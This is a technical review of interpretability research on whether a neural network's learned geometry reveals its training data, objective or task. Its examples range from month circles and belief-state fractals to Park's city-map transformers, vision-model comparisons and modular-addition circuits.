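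The new case was the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Music theorists have long known that these chords can be mapped onto one another by transposing them up or down and by inverting them, which swaps major and minor. Assigning the same co-occurrence value to all pairs of chords that these moves connect reduces the table from 300 numbers to 19 and still captures 82% of its variation. The theory then predicts that the major chords and the minor chords form two interleaved rings. In the plane with the largest eigenvalue, the rings follow the circle of fifths, the standard map of which keys are close to each other, and the average cosine similarity with the predicted positions is 0.98.

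They also reanalysed activations for 188 stars and constellations from Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter language model. Other researchers had found that these lie on a sphere that matches the night sky. Storan and colleagues predicted that the model would also contain faster-varying patterns on the sphere, equivalent to the months' second wave, and they found them in five of the seven models they examined. The evidence linking this geometry to text is weaker. They tested 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence already correlated with the true angles between stars, so it's not surprising that word vectors from those books recovered a rough sphere (cosine similarity 0.55, compared with 0.92 for Mistral). They estimate that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would close the gap, which is plausible for a model trained on much of the internet, but nobody has checked.

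### The same circle from different objectives

Word2vec learns which words occur near each other, ignoring their order, while Gemma learns to predict the next token, yet both arrange the months in a circle. Storan and colleagues also found the circle of fifths in ChordBERT, a small model trained to fill in missing chords. Since all three objectives lead to circles, if we found a circle in an unknown model, we would learn that its training data had a cyclic pattern, which we could have guessed, but very little about its training objective.

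For word vectors, stretching the circle into a long, thin ellipse needn't change the loss. Word2vec learns one set of vectors for words and another for their contexts. Karkada and colleagues point out that any invertible linear change to the word vectors leaves the loss the same if the context vectors change to compensate. To derive a circle, they assume that training starts from word and context vectors that are rotated copies of each other, so the roundness comes from the starting point.

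Number embeddings are an even stronger reason for caution. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the Fourier spectrum of number embeddings from every system tested, including GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3 and word vectors that predate transformers. The same peaks appear without any model, in the counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, because people write round numbers more often.

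Fu and colleagues then trained three networks of about 300 million parameters on identical text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer and 78 for a modern recurrent network. It stayed at chance for an LSTM, an older recurrent design, even though the LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer. A peak means that the average embedding differs between last digits, such as between numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4. If the numbers in each group scatter widely enough along the directions in which the averages differ, the groups overlap and the probe can't separate them. When they replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, a transformer trained on the result still developed the peaks,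 but the probe fell to chance. Whether the probe can separate last digits therefore reveals more about training than the peaks do, because it depends on how numbers appear in context. But it also depends on the architecture and the optimizer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

### What the next-token loss adds

Co-occurrence counts treat two words the same way whichever comes first. The loss of a language model concerns what comes next, and Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, worked out the arrangement that this loss favours. They set the network aside and let every distinct context $j$ have any vector $h_j$ and every word $z$ any vector $w_z$, with the dot product $w_z^\top h_j$ as the logit. In a finite training set, most words never follow a given context. Giving such a word a probability of exactly zero would take an infinitely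 low logit, so training keeps pushing those logits down even after the model has learned the right odds for the words that do follow. The full table of logits comes to look like

$$L \approx L^{\text{in}} + R\,L^{\text{mm}}, \qquad R \to \infty$$

Here $L^{\text{in}}$ stays finite and encodes the odds among the words that follow each context. $L^{\text{mm}}$ depends only on which words follow each context, not on how often they do.

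Two contexts might only ever be followed by "cat" or "dog", with "cat" following the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. The logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog" then has to be $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ in the first context and $-2.2$ in the second. But the part of each context's vector that separates these two words from the rest of the vocabulary is shared by both contexts, and it keeps growing during training. The angle between the vectors therefore shrinks towards zero, even though the predictions stay opposite. Anyone comparing the contexts by cosine similarity would conclude that the model treats them as the same.

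Zhao and colleagues tested this by training a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. They trained the model until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The similarities between its representations of the contexts then matched those they had calculated from the stories alone, though they judged the match mostly by comparing heat maps. Measuring only how much the contexts' sets of next words overlap gave a good approximation, including for a twelve-layer transformer.

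In a follow-up, *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied which concepts come out of this arrangement. They took the table recording which words ever follow which contexts, centred it, and found its main patterns. In toy data with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is the tulip", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. They show that, in a simplified version of training, networks learn the stronger patterns first.

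In this account the objective does affect the geometry, since contexts end up together when the same words can follow them. Models trained on game moves, which a later section covers, similarly merge positions with the same legal moves. But the theory assumes at least as many dimensions as words and a loss close to its minimum. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for 256,000 tokens, and a large model sees most long contexts only once, each followed by a single word. The theory therefore describes how training pushes the geometry of large models rather than the geometry they end up with.

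### Two ways to memorize a graph

The data and the loss do not always determine the geometry, even when a network has memorized its training data perfectly. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on graphs in which many separate paths of equal length fan out from one root. The networks had to memorize every link between neighbouring points. They were also trained on 75% of the paths to do a harder task, which was to name the first point after the root when given the point at the far end. The answer is up to ten steps from the given point, and the researchers did not reward the networks for producing the steps in between.

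Transformers predicted the right point on paths they had not been trained on, with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 points. They could do this because points on the same path had similar embeddings, so finding the answer took one comparison. A network could instead store the links as a lookup table, with an arbitrary vector for each point and a weight matrix that records which pairs are neighbours. It would then have to learn to chain up to ten lookups with only the final answer as a training signal, which should be close to impossible.

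This arrangement also appeared in networks trained only on the links, so the harder task isn't needed to produce it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The networks had room for a lookup table, since the same small networks fit the data with one when the researchers froze the embeddings. Gradient descent also finds the lookup table more easily, taking two steps on a tiny graph compared with about a hundred for the geometry. And the geometry isn't much more compact, since the lookup table needs at most twice the storage for graphs like these.

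In a simplified two-layer network, the embeddings line up with the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from a graph's links, much as word vectors line up with those of the co-occurrence matrix. A graph whose points form a ring produces a circle, as the months do. It is not yet known why deeper networks learn this geometry rather than a lookup table. Both fit the data equally well, so something about gradient descent must favor the geometry, and anyone inferring what a model is optimizing from its geometry needs to allow for that. A network without a tidy geometry may store just as much information as one that has it.

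### Keeping track of a hidden state

Co-occurrence theory predicts where a word sits. *Belief-state* theory predicts how a model's activations move as it reads. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, generated text from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a token with each move. After a token $x$, the belief state $\eta$, written as a list with one probability per hidden state, becomes

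$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ hold the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from state $i$ to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their example processes emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its states, $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_R$, are named after what comes next, and each has a starting probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, the process can't have started in $S_0$. It could have started in $S_1$, with probability $1/3 \times 1 = 1/3$, and would now be in $S_R$. Or it could have started in $S_R$, with probability $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$, and would now be in $S_0$. Dividing each probability by their sum, 1/2, gives the new beliefs: 1/3 for $S_0$, 0 for $S_1$ and 2/3 for $S_R$.

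If the next token is a 0, the same calculation gives 1/2 for $S_0$ and 1/2 for $S_1$. A reader who had seen 01 instead of 10 would be certain of $S_R$. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0 after 10, the process must have been in $S_0$, so a 1 is certain to follow. If it is 0 after 01, that 0 was the random bit, so another 0 is certain to follow. A reader who had treated the two histories as the same because they gave the same forecast could not tell whether to expect a 1 or a 0.

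Mess3 is a process with three hidden states, so each belief about its current state is a point in a triangle. Every token moves the point by one of three rules, and applying these rules repeatedly produces a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 tokens and fitted a linear regression from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The fractal appeared in the projection, even for activations left out of the fit, and became sharper during training. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle, so the method can't produce a fractal from just any activations.

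In Mess3, similar beliefs also give similar forecasts of the next token, which makes it hard to tell which of the two the geometry reflects. The researchers therefore turned to RRXOR, a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same forecast. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, and the distances between next-token forecasts with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The researchers measured these distances after fitting the activations to beliefs, which somewhat favours the match with beliefs. Still, the fit improved as the network's loss fell, so the structure developed as the network learned to predict.

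The RRXOR geometry appeared only in the combined activations of all layers, and the last layer represented it poorly. This makes sense because the last layer only has to produce the next token, so it can lose distinctions that matter only for later tokens. Someone who looks only at the last layer could therefore underestimate what the model tracks.

These distances are better evidence about the prediction target than a circle of months is. Predicting the next token doesn't require the extra distinctions, so their presence suggests that the network is tracking the process that generates the tokens. But the distances don't identify the loss, because, as Shai and colleagues note, a model trained to predict several tokens at once would need the same belief states, spread differently across its layers. Some good predictors also lack this geometry. One hand-built transformer solves RRXOR perfectly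 without representing the beliefs linearly. And the researchers did not intervene on the activations, so they can't say whether the trained network uses the beliefs it appears to contain.

### From toy processes to language models

Later work examines how a transformer computes these beliefs. The update rule processes tokens one at a time, but attention processes earlier positions in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) uses this difference to predict that the activations between the attention module and the MLP form a different fractal from the final activations, and finds the predicted fractal in transformers trained on Mess3.

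Tracking every combination of hidden states would soon become impossible in real language. Five independent processes with three states each have 243 combinations, so representing a probability for every combination takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes only 10. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on tokens that each combined the outputs of five such processes, with nothing in the data to mark the parts. During training, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions, and each process had its own subspace at right angles to the others. Networks large enough to use all 242 dimensions did much the same. Even when the processes influenced each other in ways that made separate tracking inaccurate, the networks began with separate beliefs and only gradually added dimensions to correct the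 errors. So the geometry can reflect the network's bias towards separate parts as well as the structure of the data. In this experiment, each part's beliefs corresponded exactly to its next-token forecast, so the results don't add to the evidence from RRXOR that networks represent information about tokens beyond the next one.

The geometry is less tidy in full-sized language models. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) found that the subspaces for several quantities changing at once in a text overlap instead of lying at right angles. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a search for triangles that represent mixtures of beliefs can turn up false positives in these models, because a group of features that each cover a different range of one quantity can also fill a triangle.

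*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested this directly by prompting pretrained language models with the output of a hidden Markov model, whose rules they had to infer from the prompt. It used 40 different processes. After at least 15,000 tokens of each, linear probes on the activations recovered more information about beliefs over the hidden states than next-token forecasts could explain. The surplus was larger for the processes where theory predicts a larger one, and absent where beliefs and forecasts carry the same information. These comparisons are stronger evidence than a good probe score alone, although the prompts look nothing like ordinary text.

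Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried to get closer to ordinary text by having Gemma-2-2B write documents while steering it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated feature directions. A hidden process chose the active direction, usually keeping it the same and occasionally moving it to a neighbour on a ring of eight. A 110-million-parameter transformer was then trained on the documents without access to the steering. A linear probe recovered the correct beliefs about the active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The $R^2$ was 0.41 for a second transformer, trained on text where the direction jumped anywhere instead of to a neighbour. So most of the score comes from recognising the eight directions, and the rest from knowing how they follow one another.

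Jerpelea also examined where the eight directions sit, which co-occurrence theory predicts for the months. Their average activations formed a ring in the right order, but much of it was an artefact. Just after a switch, the activations still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour, and this pulls each average towards the ones beside it. When Jerpelea used only the part of each document before the first switch, the ring vanished from the first two principal components. A weaker ring remained in other dimensions, where it explained 38% of the variation between the averages. An arbitrary order would explain 29% on average, so the effect is small, but the true order explained more than any of the 2,519 alternatives. In the transformer trained on random jumps, the true order ranked in the middle.

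## If the world stays the same and the training task changes, does the geometry change?

Answering this question requires holding the world fixed and varying only what a model has to work out about it, which nobody can do with ordinary text. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) instead built a small world, a flat map of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants each. Seven geometric tasks turn the map into training data. Each task takes the positions of a few cities and returns an answer.

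The training data doesn't include the map. Every city has a random code number, and a training example for the distance task looks like `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, where 769 is the distance in tenths of a degree. Park trained small transformers (six layers, 128 dimensions) to predict such strings one character at a time. Every network therefore has the same next-token objective, but the prediction target changes with the task. A network trained to give distances has to compute something different from one trained to give compass directions.

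### Threads, sheets and fragments

Park trained separate networks on each task, using three random seeds (sets of random starting weights), and plotted the principal components of the cities' activations at layer 5.

| Task | What the network has to give | Typical arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Threads |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Arcs |
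| Angle | The angle formed by three cities | A two-dimensional sheet |
| Perimeter | The length of the outline through several cities | Often a sheet |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | Separate fragments |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the outline of a group of others | A diffuse cloud |
| Crossing | Whether two line segments cross | None, as the networks failed to learn the task |

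The shapes were broadly the same from seed to seed, though Park judged this by eye. It isn't clear why each task produces the shape it does. Of the distance and perimeter tasks, one often gives a sheet and the other gives threads, even though a perimeter is just a sum of distances.

A linear probe for coordinates hides most of these differences. In all six tasks that the networks learned, the probe's $R^2$ for longitude and latitude was close to 1. The probe recovers a map of the world from the threads, the sheet and the fragments, though some maps are cleaner than others. It can do this because it uses only two directions out of 256 (Park joined the activations at two neighbouring characters), and the networks differ in the others. The map that Gurnee and Tegmark read out of Llama-2 is therefore compatible with many reasons why the model might need to represent where places are.

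CKA takes all the directions into account, and it does pick up the differences. Between networks trained on different tasks, it fell as low as 0.48 at layer 5, and the distance networks were the least like the others at every layer Park tested. But scores also varied substantially between networks trained on the same task from different seeds. If we don't know how two networks were trained, a low CKA between them may reflect different tasks or just different seeds.

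Some of the geometry came from the city codes rather than the map or the task. Cities whose codes begin with 0 formed separate clusters, so Park left them out of the analysis. They probably clustered because numbers in the answers never start with a zero, so a leading zero marks a string of digits as a code. Someone who didn't know how the codes worked might have thought these clusters reflected something about the cities themselves.

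### Training on several tasks

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if their architectures or types of training data differ. One reason they gave is that the more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations work well for all of them. If so, training networks on more tasks should make their representations more alike, and we can test this in Park's world.

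Park trained networks on pairs and triples of tasks and compared only networks with no task in common. Average CKA rose substantially from one task to two, then levelled off at about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6 but kept rising with the third task in layer 3. For example, a network trained on distances and triangle areas had much the same arrangement of cities as one trained on angles and compass directions. The crossing task, which no network could learn alone, became learnable alongside any other task. When a network learned all seven tasks, its first principal components showed a recognisable world map without any probe.

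Every network saw 42 million examples in total, so longer training can't explain the convergence, and Park attributes it to the variety of tasks. But each added task also brought another million distinct examples. Training a network on two million distinct examples of a single task would show how much of the effect comes from the added data.

This convergence makes it harder to infer a model's training task from its geometry. In networks trained on a single task, the arrangement of the cities visibly reflected that task. Among networks trained on two tasks, the lowest CKA at layer 5 was about 0.89 for networks with the same pair of tasks and different seeds, and about 0.84 for networks with different pairs. That gap may reflect a small remaining trace of the tasks, but the geometry of these networks mostly reflects the map, which all the tasks share. Large language models learn from text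 that poses far more than two kinds of problem, so their layout of cities probably reflects the world more than any one thing they had to predict.

These comparisons cover only part of the computation. Park recorded each city's activation as the network read the city's code, before it had read the rest of the question. Traces of the task could well be stronger near the answer. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found a contrast of this kind when it compared 16 language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The models' activations had a CKA of 0.875 before the decision and 0.274 after it. Language models mostly share a pretraining objective, so the later differences needn't come from the objective, but they show that models can represent the input similarly and still process it differently.

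### Adding cities to a finished map

Even after the geometry had converged, the tasks differed in how well new cities learned through one task carried over to the others. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on questions about them from one task at a time. If the network had a single map that served all its tasks, learning the new cities' locations from one task should have made them usable in the others. Fine-tuning on angles largely did this. After fine-tuning on distances, the network could use the new cities only for distances.

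Park then fine-tuned networks on every pair of tasks, expecting each result to match the better of the two. The pairs that fell clearly short all included distance. A linear probe fitted to the ordinary cities also misplaced the new Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much when distance was one of the tasks as when it wasn't. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as accurately as anywhere else, so the location itself did not cause these errors.

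Park suggests this happens because training on distances changes the activations in directions outside the shared map. This is still a hypothesis. Tasks that produced odd geometry when trained alone also tended to do poorly here, but that is a correlation across only seven tasks. Even so, a task may have effects that are hard to see in a network's geometry but show up when the network learns something new.

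### Changing the target for images

Image classifiers allow a cleaner version of the single-task experiment, because researchers can reuse the same pictures and change only the labels. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, the pictures show a heart that varies in size, rotation and position. Identical small networks each learned to sort them into four classes by size, horizontal position or vertical position. To see what each network was sensitive to, the study changed one property of the pictures at a time and measured how far the pattern of variation in the activations moved relative to the change in the pixels.

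In the networks that sorted by size, practically all of this sensitivity was to size. In the networks that sorted by horizontal or vertical position, the share for the position they sorted by was 72% and 73%, respectively. In a related test with eight input numbers, only two mattered for the label. Their share of the sensitivity rose from 22% before training to 93% after.

This is a rare case where the inverse inference works. The measurement uses no labels, so someone given one of these networks without its history could have worked out its target, provided the properties they chose to vary included the right one. But the task is easy for the method because the activations come from a layer close to the output, which has to distinguish the classes. In the test with eight numbers, the share was only 63% one layer earlier.

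The geometry depends on the number of classes as well as their subject. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) started with AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 1,000 categories, and used its principal components to define four broad groups of images. It then trained a similar network from scratch to distinguish only those four groups. In plots of 50,000 images by their first two principal components, the groups overlapped in the original network but were well separated in the new one. The original network must already have contained the information that distinguishes the groups, since they were defined from its activations, but training on the groups directly made that information the main thing that organised the images.

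Classification and reconstruction are different objectives in the stricter sense, because the loss changes. Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) ran small experiments with both in *SEMASIA*. In the classifiers, images of the same class gradually gathered together inside the encoder, the part of the network that compresses the image, and the layers after it added little further grouping. The researchers conclude that this organisation depends on what the network has to produce, not on the architecture alone. That makes sense, since a network that has to redraw a picture must keep some of the details that distinguish one cat from another.

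### What the objective changes in large vision models

Large vision models are harder to compare, because they differ in many ways at once. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) computed the CKA between every pair of 64 such models on 23 image datasets. Some of the models had learned to classify labelled images, some to match images with captions, and some were *self-supervised*, meaning they learned from the images alone, for example by filling in missing parts.

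The study tested whether pairs of models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on another. Across all the models and datasets, the correlation averaged 0.76. It was highest among the self-supervised models and lowest between the classifiers and the caption-matching models. Architecture and size made less difference than the objective. When the study plotted the models by similarity, the caption-matching models and most of the self-supervised ones formed separate groups.

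This suggests that we could guess an unknown model's objective by seeing which known models it resembles. But the objective and the training data are correlated in this collection. Only caption-matching models were trained on the very largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large set of labelled photographs, was a classifier. The resemblance could therefore reflect the data as much as the objective. The method would also need many known models for comparison, and it would reveal nothing about an objective that none of them had.

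The study also qualifies the Platonic hypothesis. On datasets of closely related things, such as kinds of flower, models that performed well had similar geometries. But on ImageNet, whose images are much more varied, many pairs of models performed well with quite different geometries. There seem to be several good ways to arrange a broad range of images, so the objective may have more influence on which one a model learns.

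Some of the evidence for convergence may come from how researchers measure it. Gröger and colleagues tested this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) by calculating the scores for representations whose inputs had been shuffled. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises their finding that, after correcting for chance, CKA no longer rose much with model size. Larger models still agreed more about which inputs are close neighbours, but not about the distances between those neighbours. Large models may therefore agree on which inputs are close without having the same overall geometry. This problem does not affect Park's increase from one task to two, because all the networks being compared were the same size.

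### How spread out the activations are

Researchers have also looked at how each stage of a language model's training, with its own objective, affects the overall spread of the activations. A common measure is the *effective rank*. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation along principal component $i$, it is

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The effective rank is 10 when variation is spread evenly over ten directions, and 1.4 when 90% of the variation is in one direction and 10% is in another.

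*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effective rank on 15,000 stretches of web text, using saved versions of the open OLMo and Pythia model families. During pretraining the loss fell steadily, but the effective rank dropped, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again. While it grew, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training text. Most of the improvement on trivia questions came while it shrank again. The objective was next-token prediction throughout, so the same objective can make the activations spread out at one time and contract at another. In a simplified model, Li and colleagues could reproduce the full sequence only if some tokens were more common than others and the network had fewer dimensions than tokens. Both conditions hold for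 real language models.

They then followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through three later stages. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, raised the effective rank. So did direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones, lowered the effective rank. After this last stage, the model solved more competition maths problems than before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256, which is consistent with a narrower range of answers.

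The evidence is too thin to treat a fall in effective rank as a sign of reinforcement learning. It comes mainly from one model that went through the training stages in one order, with different data at each stage, and pretraining can also produce a fall. In a statistical comparison of about 1,700 vision models, Pandolfo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a less varied dataset lowered effective rank, while pretraining on a richer one raised it. Larger models also had a higher effective rank than smaller ones of the same design. To infer anything about the objective from effective rank, one would already have to know the model's size and design, its training data, and the order of its training stages.

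Li and colleagues also found that when they kept only the ten directions with the most variation, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on science questions fell from 84% to 23%. Removing the top directions made little difference. The model therefore depends on information that a two- or three-dimensional plot of principal components leaves out, and such a plot could easily miss a trace of the objective too.

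### The activation function

Even when the data, labels and loss are fixed, how strongly the learned geometry reflects the task depends on the network's *activation function*. This is the function each neuron applies to its weighted input. ReLU, one of the most common, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends. *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) compared the two in networks with one hidden layer. The inputs came in four random clusters, and the networks had to output 0 for two clusters and 1 for the other two.

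Both kinds of network learned the task. In the Tanh networks, the hidden layer took on the structure of the labels, and clusters with the same label became harder to tell apart. The ReLU networks kept much more of the original arrangement of four clusters. Someone comparing one network of each kind might easily conclude that the Tanh network had learned to sort inputs into two groups and the ReLU network into four.

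The difference comes from how the weights change during training. For a neuron with input weights $w$ and activation function $f$, each step of training changes the weights in proportion to

$$\Delta w = \sum_i \epsilon_i\, f'(w^\top x_i)\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $\epsilon_i$ is the output error on that input multiplied by the neuron's output weight, and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is already active and 0 if it isn't. A neuron that starts out responding to one cluster therefore keeps learning from that cluster and ignores the others, so it specialises. For Tanh, the slope is close to zero wherever the neuron already responds strongly, in either direction. Most of the change then comes from inputs that the neuron doesn't yet distinguish well, which evens out its response to all the clusters with the same label.

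Alleman and colleagues tested this explanation by capping ReLU so that it also flattens out at the top. The capped networks behaved almost exactly like Tanh networks. The difference between ReLU and Tanh also appeared, to varying degrees, in convolutional networks trained on photographs. This difference depended on the data too, because adding enough noise to the inputs made the Tanh networks keep more of the input structure, as ReLU networks do.

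Many large language models use activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, smooth variants of ReLU that flatten out on only one side. If the result carries over to these models, their activations should keep a good deal of input structure that the training task didn't require.

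## Does the shape of number concepts show which calculation the model performs?

Knowing how a network arranges cities doesn't reveal how it uses that arrangement to reach an answer. The connection is easier to study in arithmetic, because researchers can write down the possible methods in advance and check which one a network uses. Small networks trained only on arithmetic that store numbers on a circle do, roughly, add them by moving around it, but at least one large language model that stores numbers on a circle adds them differently.

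### Adding on a circle

*Modular addition* works like a clock, where the total starts again after reaching a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right, a delayed jump called *grokking*.

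They then worked out how the trained network adds. Its embeddings place each number $a$ at the angle $wa$ on a circle, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $k$ is a whole number that sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The later layers combine the two inputs with the identities

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

which give the position of the total. On the 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The right answer, 1, scores 1, while 2 scores 0.87 and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

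With 113 numbers in order around one circle, the next number up would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to distinguish them clearly. The network avoids this problem by using five circles, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer scores 1 on each, for a total of 5 if the circles count equally. The next number up scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, for a total of about −2.

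A weighted sum of these five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. In this case, the network uses the circles, and researchers can say what it uses them for.

### Clocks and pizzas

The same circles can support a different calculation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method above the *clock* in *The Clock and the Pizza*. It has to multiply sines and cosines of the two inputs, which attention makes possible. They also trained a second kind of network on arithmetic modulo 59, with its attention fixed so that it added the two embeddings. Its numbers also lay on circles, but it appeared to use a method they called the *pizza*, because it works with points inside the circle.

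The pizza method takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is at the same angle but further from the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1, and their midpoints are on one line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1, so the network only has to identify the line.

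This method has a weak point that the clock doesn't. The score for an answer $c$ is

$$\left|\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos\!\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the inputs are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 and the midpoint of 11 and 5 are both at the centre, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. Using several circles helps here too, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

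When Zhong and colleagues reduced each network to a single circle, the accuracy of the fixed-attention network dropped to zero for certain gaps between the inputs, while the accuracy of the ordinary network didn't depend on the gap. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained 75%. The embeddings form circles in both networks, so plotting them would not have revealed the difference.

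Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed a strict test for circularity. For transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those models' methods for later study.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and the pizza are two different methods. They downloaded the original clock and pizza networks and looked at the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled the same disc of midpoints. Hundreds of newly trained networks of the two kinds were also nearly indistinguishable on a measure of which inputs their neurons respond to most.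 The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a similar account. It describes both networks as using an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers and the right answer is the one number in every set.

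This probably settles what the first layer of neurons receives. But Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in the outputs, which would have to come from a later step or be a matter of degree. So researchers can agree about the circles and still disagree about the algorithm, even for a one-layer network that only adds.

### A circle in another order

Researchers can also miss a circle that is present. Earlier studies of networks trained to multiply modulo a prime found waves of every frequency in the embeddings, but not the few clear circles that addition produces. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the circles appear once the numbers are put in a different order.

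The successive powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, their product is $3^5$, which is 5. We can therefore multiply two numbers by adding their exponents, which mathematicians call *discrete logarithms*. Nguyen trained a network to multiply modulo 113 and sorted the numbers by exponent. Four frequencies then stood out in the embeddings, and 496 of the 512 neurons responded almost entirely to a single frequency, whereas none did when the numbers were in ordinary counting order.

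The circles appear when the numbers are put in counting order for addition and in exponent order for multiplication, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to infer the task from the geometry. But someone has to think of trying the right order, and few concepts come with a mathematical theory that suggests one. Nguyen's evidence also comes from examining the network's embeddings and neurons rather than changing them, though the close match with the addition networks makes the explanation plausible.

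### Why a circle rather than an even spread?

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that a network trained to add modulo 97 puts both its embeddings and its output weights on circles, which need only two dimensions. This differs from the usual result for a classification task, which modular addition is, with one class for each possible answer. If training continues long after a classifier has stopped making errors, the examples of each class usually gather at a single point, and these points spread out until they are all equally far apart. Researchers call this *neural collapse*. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and 97 would need 96 dimensions.

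They explain this as a trade-off between the loss and *weight decay*, a common training penalty on large weights. The loss is lower for the even spread, which separates the classes better, while the penalty is lower for arrangements that use fewer dimensions. For $K$ classes, their measure of the penalty is $\sqrt{2K}$ for the circle and $\sqrt{K(K-1)}$ for the even spread. With 97 classes, that is 13.9 against 96.5, a difference of 82.6, while the circle's loss is only about 0.24 higher. The circle therefore has the lower total of loss and penalty whenever the penalty's coefficient is above $0.24/82.6 \approx 0.003$. Adding more classes increases the difference in penalty but hardly changes the difference in loss.

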